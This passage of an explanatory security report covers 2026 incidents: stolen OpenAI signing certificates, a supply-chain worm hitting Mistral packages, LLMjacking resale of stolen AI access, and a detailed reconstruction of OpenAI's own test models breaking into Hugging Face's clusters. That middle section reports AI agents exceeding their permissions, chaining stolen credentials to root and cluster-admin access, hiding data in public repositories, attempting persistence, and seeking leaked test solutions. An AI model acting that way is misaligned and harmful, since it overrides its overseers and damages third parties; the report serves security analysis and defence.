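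The repositories also held the certificates with which OpenAI signs its applications for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Computers use these certificates to verify that a program comes from the company it names. With a stolen certificate, criminals could make a fake ChatGPT application look genuine, and so more convincing than the fake AI tools that already spread infostealers. OpenAI replaced the certificates and asked Mac users to update their applications by 12 June, when it planned to revoke the old macOS certificate. Revoking it immediately could have stopped Macs from opening newly downloaded copies of OpenAI's genuine applications. In the meantime, OpenAI worked with platform providers to block notarisation, Apple's separate approval, for new software signed with the old certificate, so that Macs would refuse to open a fake by default.

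OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It says customers' passwords and API keys were not affected, and that it saw no misuse of the stolen credentials and no malware signed with its certificates. OpenAI does not mention model weights by name, but they would be part of its intellectual property.

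Most of this describes what OpenAI had looked for and not found two days into the incident. Its checks included reviewing every approval Apple had given to software under the old certificates and examining its published software for changes. It also hired an outside firm to investigate. The stolen credentials remain a concern. OpenAI says it replaced all credentials in the affected repositories, which would make the stolen ones useless if its list was complete. Aqua Security's experience in March shows the danger of an incomplete list.

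OpenAI had a similar incident six weeks earlier. On 31 March, a build process that signed its Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of Axios, another widely used library. The Hacker News attributes the malicious version to a North Korean group. OpenAI replaced its Mac certificates then too, and began phasing in settings that make a computer wait before installing newly published packages. The two employees' devices did not have these settings yet. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download on those devices.

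### Mistral's packages

The worm infected packages from several companies, including the French AI developer Mistral. Mistral publishes free libraries that let other people's programs use its models. In its notice, Mistral (2026) traces the incident to one developer's device and says its infrastructure was not affected.

Malicious versions of three of Mistral's npm packages were available for about three hours, from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 the next morning, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026). They did no harm by themselves because they tried to run a file that did not exist. The malicious Python package, version 2.4.6, was also available for roughly three hours, and it did work. As soon as a program loaded it on a Linux machine, it started a hidden process that collected credentials. LiteLLM, which can send requests to Mistral's models, was not exposed this time because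 it contacts Mistral directly rather than through the package.

TeamPCP then offered to sell about five gigabytes of what it said was Mistral's internal source code for $25,000, and threatened to publish it if nobody paid. Mistral's notice does not address this offer. Both accounts can be true, since a developer's device may contain copies of source code or a token that gives access to repositories, even if an intruder never enters the company's servers. But TeamPCP's description is poor evidence of what the data contains, and five gigabytes would be far too small for the weights of a large model.

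### Why valid provenance records did not help

The malicious TanStack packages came with valid provenance records. A provenance record is a signed statement of the source code and build process a package came from. It is meant to help users tell a genuine release from one someone else uploaded under the same name.

The record for TanStack correctly named the project's repository, release process and main branch. Nobody had forged anything, but the record did not cover whether another program had interfered with the build, so even a careful user who checked the signature and the name of the build process would have accepted the package.

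Some reports said the packages met Build Level 3, a high grade in SLSA's standard. SLSA disputes this. The records npm supports by default reach only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build cannot tamper with another's cache and no build can reach the signing keys. SLSA argues that a service meeting those rules would have blocked this attack. It has an interest in defending its standard, but the argument fits the facts, since the attacker needed both the shared cache and the token. SLSA also accepts that its levels do not cover the unsafe setting that first let a stranger's code run.

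The one obvious anomaly was that both release runs failed, yet new packages appeared on npm while they were running. An alert for that combination would have caught the attack within minutes, but the usual provenance tools do not check whether a run succeeded.

Provenance can work better against a thief who publishes from outside the normal process. For example, GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that Mistral's repository had no version 2.4.6, the version number of the malicious Python package, and no record of a build for it. Software that required a record from Mistral's own release process could have rejected the package. The LiteLLM packages of March also bypassed the project's build process, but LiteLLM only started to adopt publishing with provenance after the attack, so users had no reason to expect such a record.

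LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process by separating the build steps, beginning a move to short-lived publishing credentials and signing its Docker images. On 21 October 2026, attackers compromised the new process and used it to build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0, according to LiteLLM (2026). The malware stole credentials and could load tools for controlling the machine remotely. The attackers reached the container registries as well as PyPI, so the malware could also be in the official Docker image, whose users had escaped the March attack.

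## How did credentials carry an intruder through Hugging Face's clusters?

An intruder who gets into one program can use the credentials stored around it to take over many of a company's servers. This happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the intruder was a set of its own models under test. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published six days later, is an unusually frank account of the attack and the configuration mistakes that aided it.

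In May 2024, Hugging Face had detected an earlier intrusion, into Spaces, its service for hosting small AI applications. Application owners store secrets there, such as keys for outside services, and Hugging Face suspected that someone had read some of them. It revoked the Hugging Face tokens among them and advised users to replace their keys and switch to tokens with narrower permissions. Those secrets belonged mostly to customers, whereas the 2026 intruder mainly collected the company's own.

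### How long the attack lasted

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last at 14:14 on Monday 13 July. It sorted them into about 6,280 groups of related actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals.

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Preparation outside Hugging Face |
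| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over Kubernetes servers, joining the company's network |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials, reaching source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to stay, cleaning up |

The intruder entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, as Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, so it spent about two and a half days inside. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* describes 4.5 days of havoc, but that figure covers the whole record, and more than a quarter of the actions came before the intruder entered those systems.

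The true number of actions may be higher. Hugging Face says it reconstructed them from logs on one outside server that the intruder had used (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, later counted roughly 700 agents (copies of the models, each working on its own task) that attacked Hugging Face directly (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Some of them may have left no trace on that server.

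### From a dataset to a running program

Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview them in a browser. The programs that do this, called workers, run in Kubernetes pods and read each dataset's configuration to find its data. The intruder published a dataset whose configuration pointed to files on the worker itself. The worker opened them and returned the contents as though they were rows of data.

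These files contained the worker's source code and its environment variables, including AWS keys and a permanent database password, according to *Every credential was a read* (2026) by Delinea, which sells software that controls access to credentials. The worker could fetch data only from a list of approved web addresses, but this restriction did not apply to local files. The list had already blocked attempts to reach the instance metadata service. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that the worker had been blocking these attempts for several days and nobody had reacted.

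A second flaw let the intruder run programs. The worker treated part of the configuration as a template, a text with blanks for a program to fill in, and carried out instructions the intruder had put in the blanks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described both flaws as ways to run code. Elastic notes that the later timeline corrects this, because the first flaw only let the intruder read files.

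The intruder also needed user accounts to publish datasets. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report says one of the company's agents had found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on 10 July. Such finds are not unusual. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working credentials for various services in 6,003 public datasets, about 37 per affected dataset. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, makes a tool for finding leaked keys.

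OpenAI's models eventually ran programs on 41 workers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls them 41 production servers, but several workers can share one server.

### From one pod to the whole server

At 10:10 UTC on Saturday, the intruder read the pod's service account token, which let it send requests to the cluster's control server but gave it few rights.

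The next credential belonged to the node, the Kubernetes term for a server in a cluster. Hugging Face had not blocked pods from reaching the instance metadata service, so the intruder could fetch the node's temporary AWS credentials. AWS's version of Kubernetes accepts these as proof that a request comes from the node.

A node has to give its pods their tokens, so Kubernetes lets it request new ones for them. The intruder, posing as the node, requested tokens for the storage driver, a program that connects pods to disks. These tokens lasted 24 hours and carried far more rights than the worker's. The crucial one, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, was the right to create pods anywhere in the cluster, which Hugging Face had granted to the storage driver.

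Hugging Face also had no rule that rejected pods with full access to the host. At 19:53 the intruder started one with the node's files mounted in it, which gave the intruder full control (root access) of the node. The PCPJack worm tries to escape its container the same way. The intruder then set up a group of pods that recreated themselves across eleven nodes, so deleting the pods would not have been enough to remove the intruder.

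The intrusion seems to have depended on the storage driver's rights. OpenAI's report describes another agent that obtained a node's credentials and tried to read the cluster's Secrets directly. Kubernetes denied the request because a node's identity does not have that right.

Six minutes after gaining root access, the intruder logged in to the database with the password it had found in the worker's environment. Hugging Face checked the database's audit log and found no changes, and its network records show no bulk copying.

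### One object with 136 keys

Between 20:23 and 21:32, the intruder read the cluster's Secrets, one of which held 136 keys. Kubernetes controls access to a Secret as a whole, so anyone allowed to read one of these keys could read all of them. According to Hugging Face's timeline, everything the intruder did afterwards stemmed from this Secret.

One of the keys let new devices join the company's virtual private network (VPN). Hugging Face had issued the key for build automation, and the network's rules let devices labeled for that purpose reach the build systems. The intruder used the key 181 times, mostly from a single outside server. Hugging Face had allowed access to its source code only from its own network, but according to OpenAI's report, the VPN credentials let OpenAI's models get around this restriction.

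Another key belonged to a connector, a program that gives staff and tools access to the clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential for every cluster and had put the connector's account in a Kubernetes group with unlimited rights. At 22:43 the intruder became an administrator of two clusters within one second, about twelve and a half hours after it had read its first service account token.

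The two companies describe the extent of this access differently. Hugging Face found traces of the intruder on most of the clusters that gave the connector these rights. OpenAI says its models saw a list of about 54 clusters. It says they gained administrator access to one, which they used only to take inventory, and created a pod with full access to the host in another. Hugging Face is better placed to know because it has the clusters' logs, while OpenAI may have listed only what it could confirm from its models' records.

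### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a stolen token

The intruder also took a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. In such a system, a login service issues a token containing the holder's identity and an expiry time, and signs it with the private key. Other servers check the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If the signature is correct, they trust the token's contents.

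A thief who steals the signing key can create tokens for any identity the system recognises, whereas a single stolen token lets them act as only one user or program until it expires or someone revokes it. Servers accept the forged tokens because their signatures are genuine. Revoking a forged token achieves little when the thief can make another, so the company has to replace the key. That also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it, so the users and programs that depend on those tokens need new ones. Delinea says companies put off replacing signing keys for this reason.

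Delinea also goes too far in claiming that a forged token leaves defenders nothing to detect. The token looks genuine, but it may arrive from an unfamiliar address, and a company that logs every token it issues will have no record of a forged one.

According to Delinea, the intruder was only seen using the forged tokens to read its own private datasets. OpenAI later contradicted this, reporting that one of its agents used a forged token on 12 July to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. OpenAI could draw on its own models' records and had no obvious reason to invent a more damaging version. Hugging Face has since replaced the key.

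### Writing to the source code

The last important credential was a token for a GitHub App, an identity that lets a program work with code stored on GitHub. The token allowed its holder to change code and propose changes for review. OpenAI reports that its models downloaded four of Hugging Face's private repositories. On 13 July they also changed one repository, opened a draft proposal, and triggered an automatic check that contacted an outside address. Someone closed the proposal and deleted the branch before the change reached a release.

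noze's summary of Hugging Face's review mentions no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, which is hard to square with OpenAI's account. The review may have covered only what remained after the branch was gone. Delinea adds that execution policies blocked the intruder from compromising the build system. Even so, the TanStack attack in May had also begun with a stranger's proposal and an automatic check, so the draft was more than a harmless test of permissions.

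### Did ten of the twelve steps only read a credential?

Delinea divides the attack into twelve steps. It concludes that in ten of them the intruder only read a credential, and that in the other two it created tokens from something it had already read, but Delinea's labels for the steps give a different count.

| Delinea's label | Steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 4 | The worker's environment, the service account token, the node's credentials, the 136 keys |
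| Access | 4 | Using the database password, the VPN key, the connector's credential and the signing key |
| Mint | 2 | Creating tokens for the node and the storage driver |
| Execution | 1 | Running a program on the worker |
| Entry | 1 | Uploading the dataset |

The total is ten only if logging in to a database and running a program on someone else's server count as reading. Forging tokens with the signing key is also closer to creating than to reading. The twelve steps leave out the pod that gave the intruder root access, although Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* includes it in a list of only seven.

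Delinea argues more convincingly that the intruder did not have to defeat a login system inside Hugging Face, since it used valid credentials or valid keys to make new ones. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise finds that the intruder relied mostly on exposed service credentials once it could run programs.

But the intruder could have done much less with the same stolen credentials if the storage driver had not been able to create pods, or if the connector's credential had worked on only one cluster. Delinea's article describes the decisive steps as failures of authorisation, and that description fits the timeline better than the article's title does.

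### What the intruder could not reach, and what it took

Permissions and network restrictions stopped the intruder in several places. AWS denied every request to change cloud resources because the node's role did not allow such changes. The destructive requests would have done no damage even if AWS had allowed them, because the intruder sent them in a test mode that only checks permissions. Other rules denied 84 operations on stored credentials and cluster keys. The main production database accepted connections only over a private link from approved addresses, and the intruder never connected to it.

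The only customer data that Hugging Face found the intruder had reached was in five datasets. They contained solutions to the hacking tests that the models were taking, and the models were apparently looking for those solutions. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and its published container images and packages matched their expected contents. The company itself lost more, including source code and credentials for its cloud accounts and workplace chat.

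The intruder also used public repositories on Hugging Face to store files, including stolen ones, and to pass on instructions. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two of these repositories, from which researchers retrieved 510 of 544 objects, including stolen files that were largely intact. Those objects came from less than nine hours of the attack. OpenAI says its models encrypted some of what they stored this way, but Hugging Face could not assume that only the intruder had copies of its secrets.

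### An alert that did not wake anyone

Several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools detected the attack. A system that uses language models to sort security alerts connected the signals correctly but rated the result as too minor to call the engineer on duty. Hugging Face admits that it lost "precious time" as a result. The intruder entered on a Saturday, and Hugging Face did not cut off the intruder's access until Monday.

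Most of the damage came from a few actions. Delinea counted 271 actions, or 1.5% of those recorded, in the three phases when the intruder moved through the internal systems. A person looking for a flood of unusual activity on Saturday evening could easily have missed them. But the intruder read the 136 keys more than ten hours after stealing the first service account token. If the signals were clear by the afternoon, an engineer who responded promptly might have prevented the rest. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

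### When hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face then tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the logs and work out what thousands of automated actions had done. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI whose weights can be downloaded, and ran it on its own servers.

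The intruder compressed and scrambled the data it sent out, so a simple search of the captured traffic found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help reverse the scrambling, which revealed the rest. Without that step, the company could have left most of the secrets off its list of credentials to replace. Hugging Face estimates that AI reduced days of analysis to hours.

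The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that security researchers had already complained about such refusals. A provider cannot easily tell from the text of a request alone whether it comes from an investigator or from an attacker who wants the same code explained. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safety measures. It recommends that companies have a capable model ready to run on their own servers before an incident. This also avoids sending an outside provider the credentials in the logs, many of which may still work.

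### Replacing everything

Hugging Face closed the two flaws in its dataset processing, blocked pods from the metadata service, and shut down the connector to rebuild it. It replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the intruder never accessed, and rebuilt one core cluster from scratch as a precaution. Delinea considers this work the largest burden of the incident. A company may be unable to prove where a thief used a permanent credential that many systems share.

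The stolen credentials also helped identify the intruder. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried it out. Four days later, while investigating an alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI warned Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced.

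## How do thieves make money from stolen AI access?

OpenAI's models stole Hugging Face's credentials while looking for the answers to a test, but criminals who steal the same kinds of credentials usually want money. One way they make it is by selling access to the victim's AI models. This is a form of LLMjacking, which means using or reselling someone else's access to AI models at the owner's expense. The thief only needs a key or account that the provider will accept and bill, not the model's weights or the owner's data.

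The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who entered a server through an old flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They copied the server's cloud credentials and tried to use Anthropic's Claude through the victim's AWS account. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services. It also referred to an open-source program that lets many people share a pool of model accounts, so Brucato inferred that the attackers meant to sell access.

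Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* dates the first version of that sharing program to April 2023, before the practice had a name. Communities formed around such programs on 4chan and Discord, where people used other people's accounts to make sexual images, write scripts or do their homework. Users in Russia, Iran and China also got around bans on ChatGPT this way. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to AWS's model service on one day in July 2024, according to CyberInsider. The hijackers had access to DeepSeek's R1 model the day after its release in January 2025.

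In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, and two months later it named four defendants, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleged that the group collected customers' keys from public sources, used them to reach Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and sold access with instructions for getting around the safeguards. Buyers allegedly made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft described the group as made up of people who wrote the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and users.

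By November 2026, Google's security teams had found a similar division of labour in several break-ins. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) explains that one group breaks into companies and another runs an "LLM Mixer", Google's term for a service that pools stolen access and sells it to subscribers.

### From a stolen key to a paying customer

The thief first has to find out what a key can do without alerting its owner. The attackers in Brucato's case sent AWS a deliberately invalid request. AWS denied access if the account could not use the model, and reported the request as invalid if it could. The model produced no text either way, so the test left no charge for the owner to notice. The attackers also checked whether the account recorded prompts, which AWS's standard log leaves out.

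Other thieves test stolen access by sending a real request but asking for an answer of only one token, the unit of text by which providers bill, as Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* describes. These tests can follow a theft almost immediately. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six rented Google Cloud machines that took 53 decoy AWS credentials over six days and tried them on Amazon's cheapest model within ten seconds of taking them.

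If the credential has broad rights, the thief can also switch on models that the owner never used. Permiso, another cloud security company, saw attackers check which models were available, request access to others and then run them. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* reproduces a case from FortiGuard Labs, security company Fortinet's research team. The attacker used a leaked permanent AWS key with full administrator rights to create a new user, subscribe to paid models through AWS's marketplace, and run them at the victim's expense. FortiGuard Labs treats this as part of the resale trade, but the case shows only that the attacker used the models. A key limited to running one model would not have let the attacker create a user or buy subscriptions.

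Thieves sell access through a relay, a server that sits between their customers and the real provider. Each customer gets a new key from the thief and sends requests to the relay. The relay picks a stolen key, forwards the request to the provider and returns the answer, so customers never see a stolen key they could copy. One relay that Sysdig examined held 55 keys for DeepSeek alone. Spreading the requests over many accounts keeps each owner's bill lower, so the theft goes unnoticed for longer.

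Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that many relays run on two open-source programs, new-api and one-api, which also handle customers' billing. Many of the relays' advertisements appear on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Business Standard (2026) reports that in one case in May 2026, the security company CrowdStrike saw traffic of nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

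Owners eventually notice the theft and revoke the key. Jet Night, one of the LLM Mixers, has announced several outages on Telegram, probably because of revoked keys. Resellers therefore need a steady supply of new keys or a way to make them. Some attackers in Google's cases left themselves extra accounts, one of which looked like an internal tool for reducing bills. Another attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around the provider's rate limits, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

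### Keys that owners publish by mistake

Thieves can get some keys without breaking in, by running programs that search published code for keys developers have left there. As an experiment, Permiso put an AWS key on GitHub on 25 June 2024. AWS warned the company the same day, according to SC Media, but did not restrict the key until 1 August, and the policy it applied did not yet cover its model service. It blocked further use of the models on 6 August, six weeks after the leak. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a similar experiment with keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit, in which bots tested the keys and tried to run models with them.

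Thieves also find credentials in public storage. Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* covers a November 2025 attack that began with credentials in publicly readable AWS buckets, which also held reference data for AI models. The credentials had limited rights, but they let the attacker change a small program that ran with greater rights and become an administrator in less than ten minutes. The attacker then ran several models and rented an expensive GPU server in the victim's name.

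If developers build keys into an app, anyone who installs it can extract them. Some keys are meant to be visible, such as the Maps key that a website usually includes in a page showing a Google map. KPMG, citing news reports, describes a default setting in Google Cloud that can give old keys of this kind access to Gemini as well. It says the setting worsened the losses of a three-person team in Mexico that normally paid $180 a month. The team's bill rose by more than $82,000 in 48 hours after someone stole its key.

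### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Resellers can also use AI servers that require no key. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, set up decoys of such servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) connects part of this traffic to silver.inc, a website that sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. The site advertised on Discord and Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

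Cohen and Fogel describe three roles. Scanners look for open AI servers, a second set of machines tests which models each server offers and how good the answers are, and silver.inc sells the access. The evidence linking silver.inc to the testing machines is stronger than the evidence linking it to the scanners. The tests came two to eight hours after public scanning, so the operation may run its own scanners or read the results that search engines such as Shodan publish. Pillar Security attributes the business to someone who uses the name "Hecker", mainly because that name appeared in the greeting on the site's administration page.

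Cohen and Fogel's longer account attributes the 35,000 sessions to several attackers, so FortiGuard Labs and others are mistaken in citing that figure as the size of the operation. By late January, a separate campaign to find MCP servers made up 60% of the traffic, and Silver.inc's share is unknown. The sessions were also attempts against decoys, so they show how hard the attackers were looking for open servers but not how much access they found to sell.

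### How large can the bill get?

The most a thief can spend in a day depends on four quantities:

**Daily loss = tokens allowed per minute × 1,440 minutes × price per token × number of regions or accounts**

In 2024, Brucato calculated the cost of using Claude 2 on AWS at the full limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in each region. A thousand tokens cost $0.008 as input and $0.024 as output, or $0.016 on average if the thief uses equal amounts of both. At that rate, one region costs $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Four regions cost $46,080 a day, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of $46,000.

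Brucato calculated this maximum from AWS's limits, not from a bill that Sysdig observed. A thief would reach it only by using the full allowance in all four regions around the clock. The estimate is also high because it assumes equal amounts of input and output, while people who use chatbots and coding agents tend to send much more text than they get back. If nine tokens in ten were input, the same traffic would cost $27,648.

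The maximum a victim can be charged rises in proportion to the model's price. Sysdig later estimated it at more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus. By 2026, several victims had received bills of this size. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) adds two from Okta's research, including one charged to a software architect for usage in April that he had never authorised.

| Victim | Unauthorised charges | Period | Reported by |
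|---|---|---|---|
| Software architect | $25,000 | Not stated | Kirk |
| Three-person team in Mexico | Over $82,000 | 48 hours | KPMG |
| Some of Google's clients | Over $100,000 | One day | Help Net Security |
| Company whose keys supplied Jet Night | Nearly $1 million | Under 8 hours | Help Net Security |
| Unit 42's client | Nearly $1 million | Not stated | Unit 42 |

Kirk also mentions an organisation that lost nearly $1 million, so Google, Unit 42 and Okta may all be describing the same case. Security companies also choose which cases to publish, and a thief who takes $200 a month from a large company may never appear in a report.

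The Jet Night case shows how far the limits have moved since 2024. The supplier made more than 500,000 calls, which cost about $2 each. At Claude 2's average price of $16 per million tokens, each call would have used 125,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Newer models may cost more per token, which would make the calls shorter. Even so, the figure fits coding agents much better than people asking a chatbot questions. Coding agents send large parts of a project and the conversation so far with every step. At Claude 2's price, the supplier would also have needed about 130 million tokens a minute, 260 times what AWS allowed in one region in 2024. Either the victim had a very high limit or the supplier spread the calls over many projects.

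Google writes that costs can reach six figures "in a matter of hours", though TechRadar gives the time as six minutes. At the Jet Night pace, costs would reach $100,000 in about 48 minutes.

According to Unit 42, owners notice the theft late because many providers bill at the end of a cycle and don't limit how many tokens an account can use unless the customer sets a spending cap. A thief with a privileged account can remove that cap and turn off the alerts. Unit 42 adds that victims are unlikely to get their money back.

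### What do the buyers get?

Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google concludes that Jet Night can only profit by using stolen keys. Unit 42 makes the same argument about discount sellers generally, because they would lose money if they bought tokens at full price and resold them for less.

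The argument is strong for Jet Night because Google also traced stolen keys to the service. It is weaker for other sellers, because a low price does not show where the access came from. A seller can also save money by using a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, or earn more by overcharging.

Two studies suggest that some unofficial services supply a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services whose addresses appear in the code of 187 research papers, and tested three of them in detail. Of the 24 model endpoints tested, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the three services. An unreliable connection could also lower a score, so the drop alone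 doesn't prove that a different model was answering. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four have since closed.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Answers differed measurably from the official model's at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request, and the researchers could confirm from the account balance that one of the five charged for the extra tokens. They found no malicious code in 3,332 answers, but four relays returned tool calls, which are instructions for the customer's software to carry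 out an action, even though the researchers had switched them off in the request.

Neither study looked for stolen keys, and many unofficial sellers probably don't use them. The ten relays that charged at least the official price could cover their costs without stolen keys. Wu and colleagues also left out relays that accept only cryptocurrency, which may well include more of the criminal ones. A seller with stolen keys has less reason to substitute a cheaper model, because the victim pays for the expensive one.

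Buyers also give the seller everything they type. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes a service called Poison Claude, which gives customers a key and settings that send their Claude Code traffic to its own server. Such a seller has to read the prompts to forward them, and can resell them as training data for other models. Unit 42 warns that sellers may also search developers' sessions for sensitive data, so buyers could become victims themselves.

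### Is resale better business than mining or extortion?

Google expects criminals to prioritize LLMjacking over cryptocurrency mining, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Criminals earn only a little per hour by mining on a hijacked processor, while some stolen keys can be used to run up six-figure charges for model use in a day.

| Use of stolen access | What the thief needs | Main difficulty |
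|---|---|---|
| Mining | Any server | Earns little per machine |
| Resale | Working keys, a relay, customers | Owners revoke the keys |
| Extortion | Data the victim wants to keep private | The victim may refuse to pay |
| Further attacks | A working key or an open model server | Pays only if the attacks succeed |

Resellers earn much less than their victims lose, however. Jet Night would need nearly 17,000 subscribers for a month to take in $1 million, and its supplier spent that much of one company's money in less than eight hours. A reseller on silver.inc's terms would take in more, perhaps $400,000 to $600,000 for the same usage, if customers paid by the token. Resellers also have to find customers and keep a service running, while a miner can sell the coins on an exchange.

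Campaigns like PoeLLM still mine cryptocurrency partly because mining also works on the many servers that hold no AI keys. An attacker who controls an AI gateway can both mine and steal AI access, as in Microsoft's LiteLLM case.

A thief who has only a provider key can threaten little beyond a larger bill, so extortion depends on what else the thief has found. In the Mercor and Mistral cases, Lapsus$ and TeamPCP used data and source code to extort victims. In one of Google's cases, the attacker also searched a company's data warehouse for passwords and sensitive columns, so a company that discovers LLMjacking on its cloud account has to check what the intruder read.

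### Stolen models as attack tools

Some thieves keep the access for their own attacks, as the React2Keys attacker did with victims' Claude Code accounts. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig watched someone use an open Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Clark (2026) could describe its workings in *LLMjacking evolved*. One stage identified the software on a target, another matched it to known flaws, and further stages wrote attacks and searched captured files for passwords. A controlling stage chose each next step until the tool could run commands on the target. The tool's own code, rather than the model, then checked whether an attack had worked.

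The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and the developer kept adding stages and rewriting old ones throughout. Two days later the tool connected again with all the stages in place. It requested seven models by name, including three commercial ones that Ollama does not supply, so the developer had probably built it for paid APIs and switched to the free server to save money. An open server also has no provider that might read the requests and close the account.

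Every target was on a private network, and the applications were invented for practice, although Clark calls the user an attacker in the title. Clark accepts that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, but using someone else's server without permission is still theft. Sysdig's Crystal Morin told IT Brew, in *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, that the company had not seen the tool used against a third party.

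An earlier case did involve a real target. In March 2026, Zenity Labs, the research team of an AI agent security company, recorded several people connecting hacking tools to open Ollama and LiteLLM servers. One was only setting up the tools. Another directed an agent at a French auction site and repeatedly told it to try again, according to a passage that ThreatCluster reproduces. Zenity Labs blocked the attack before it finished.

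Attackers used stolen API keys to run AI agents that stole more keys in a campaign from 3 October to 5 November 2026. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* summarises Amazon's account. The agents looked for open gateways and app builders such as LiteLLM and Dify, took the keys, tested them and added them to a shared pool. They then charged their own model requests to the pooled keys. Amazon discovered this because some requests went to its decoys, and each carried the agent's record of what it had done so far. The records list hundreds of targets, though Amazon warns that the agents did not necessarily get into all of them. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the groups behind the campaigns were linked to China.

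## Have model weights been stolen this way?

Thieves who resell AI access do not get the models' weights. As of 5 December 2026, no leading AI developer had confirmed that someone took an unreleased model's weights with stolen credentials or by breaking into a server, and no public report had established such a theft. Weights have leaked in other ways, as in March 2023, when copies of Meta's LLaMA, which Meta was sharing only with approved researchers, appeared on 4chan.

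Several incidents in 2026 sounded like the theft of a model but were something else.

| What the outsider did | What the outsider has afterwards | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Took the weights | A copy to run anywhere, without the developer's safeguards | None confirmed |
| Reached the weights | A chance to copy or alter the file | Prime Intellect, November 2026 |
| Misused access | Answers from the model, until the developer closes the account | Claude Mythos, April 2026 |
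| Copied the behaviour | A different model, trained on the first one's answers | Alleged campaigns against Claude, 2026 |

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely, and offered it to about 40 companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) said Bloomberg's source was one person familiar with the matter, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The screenshots and demonstration are good evidence that the group could use the model.

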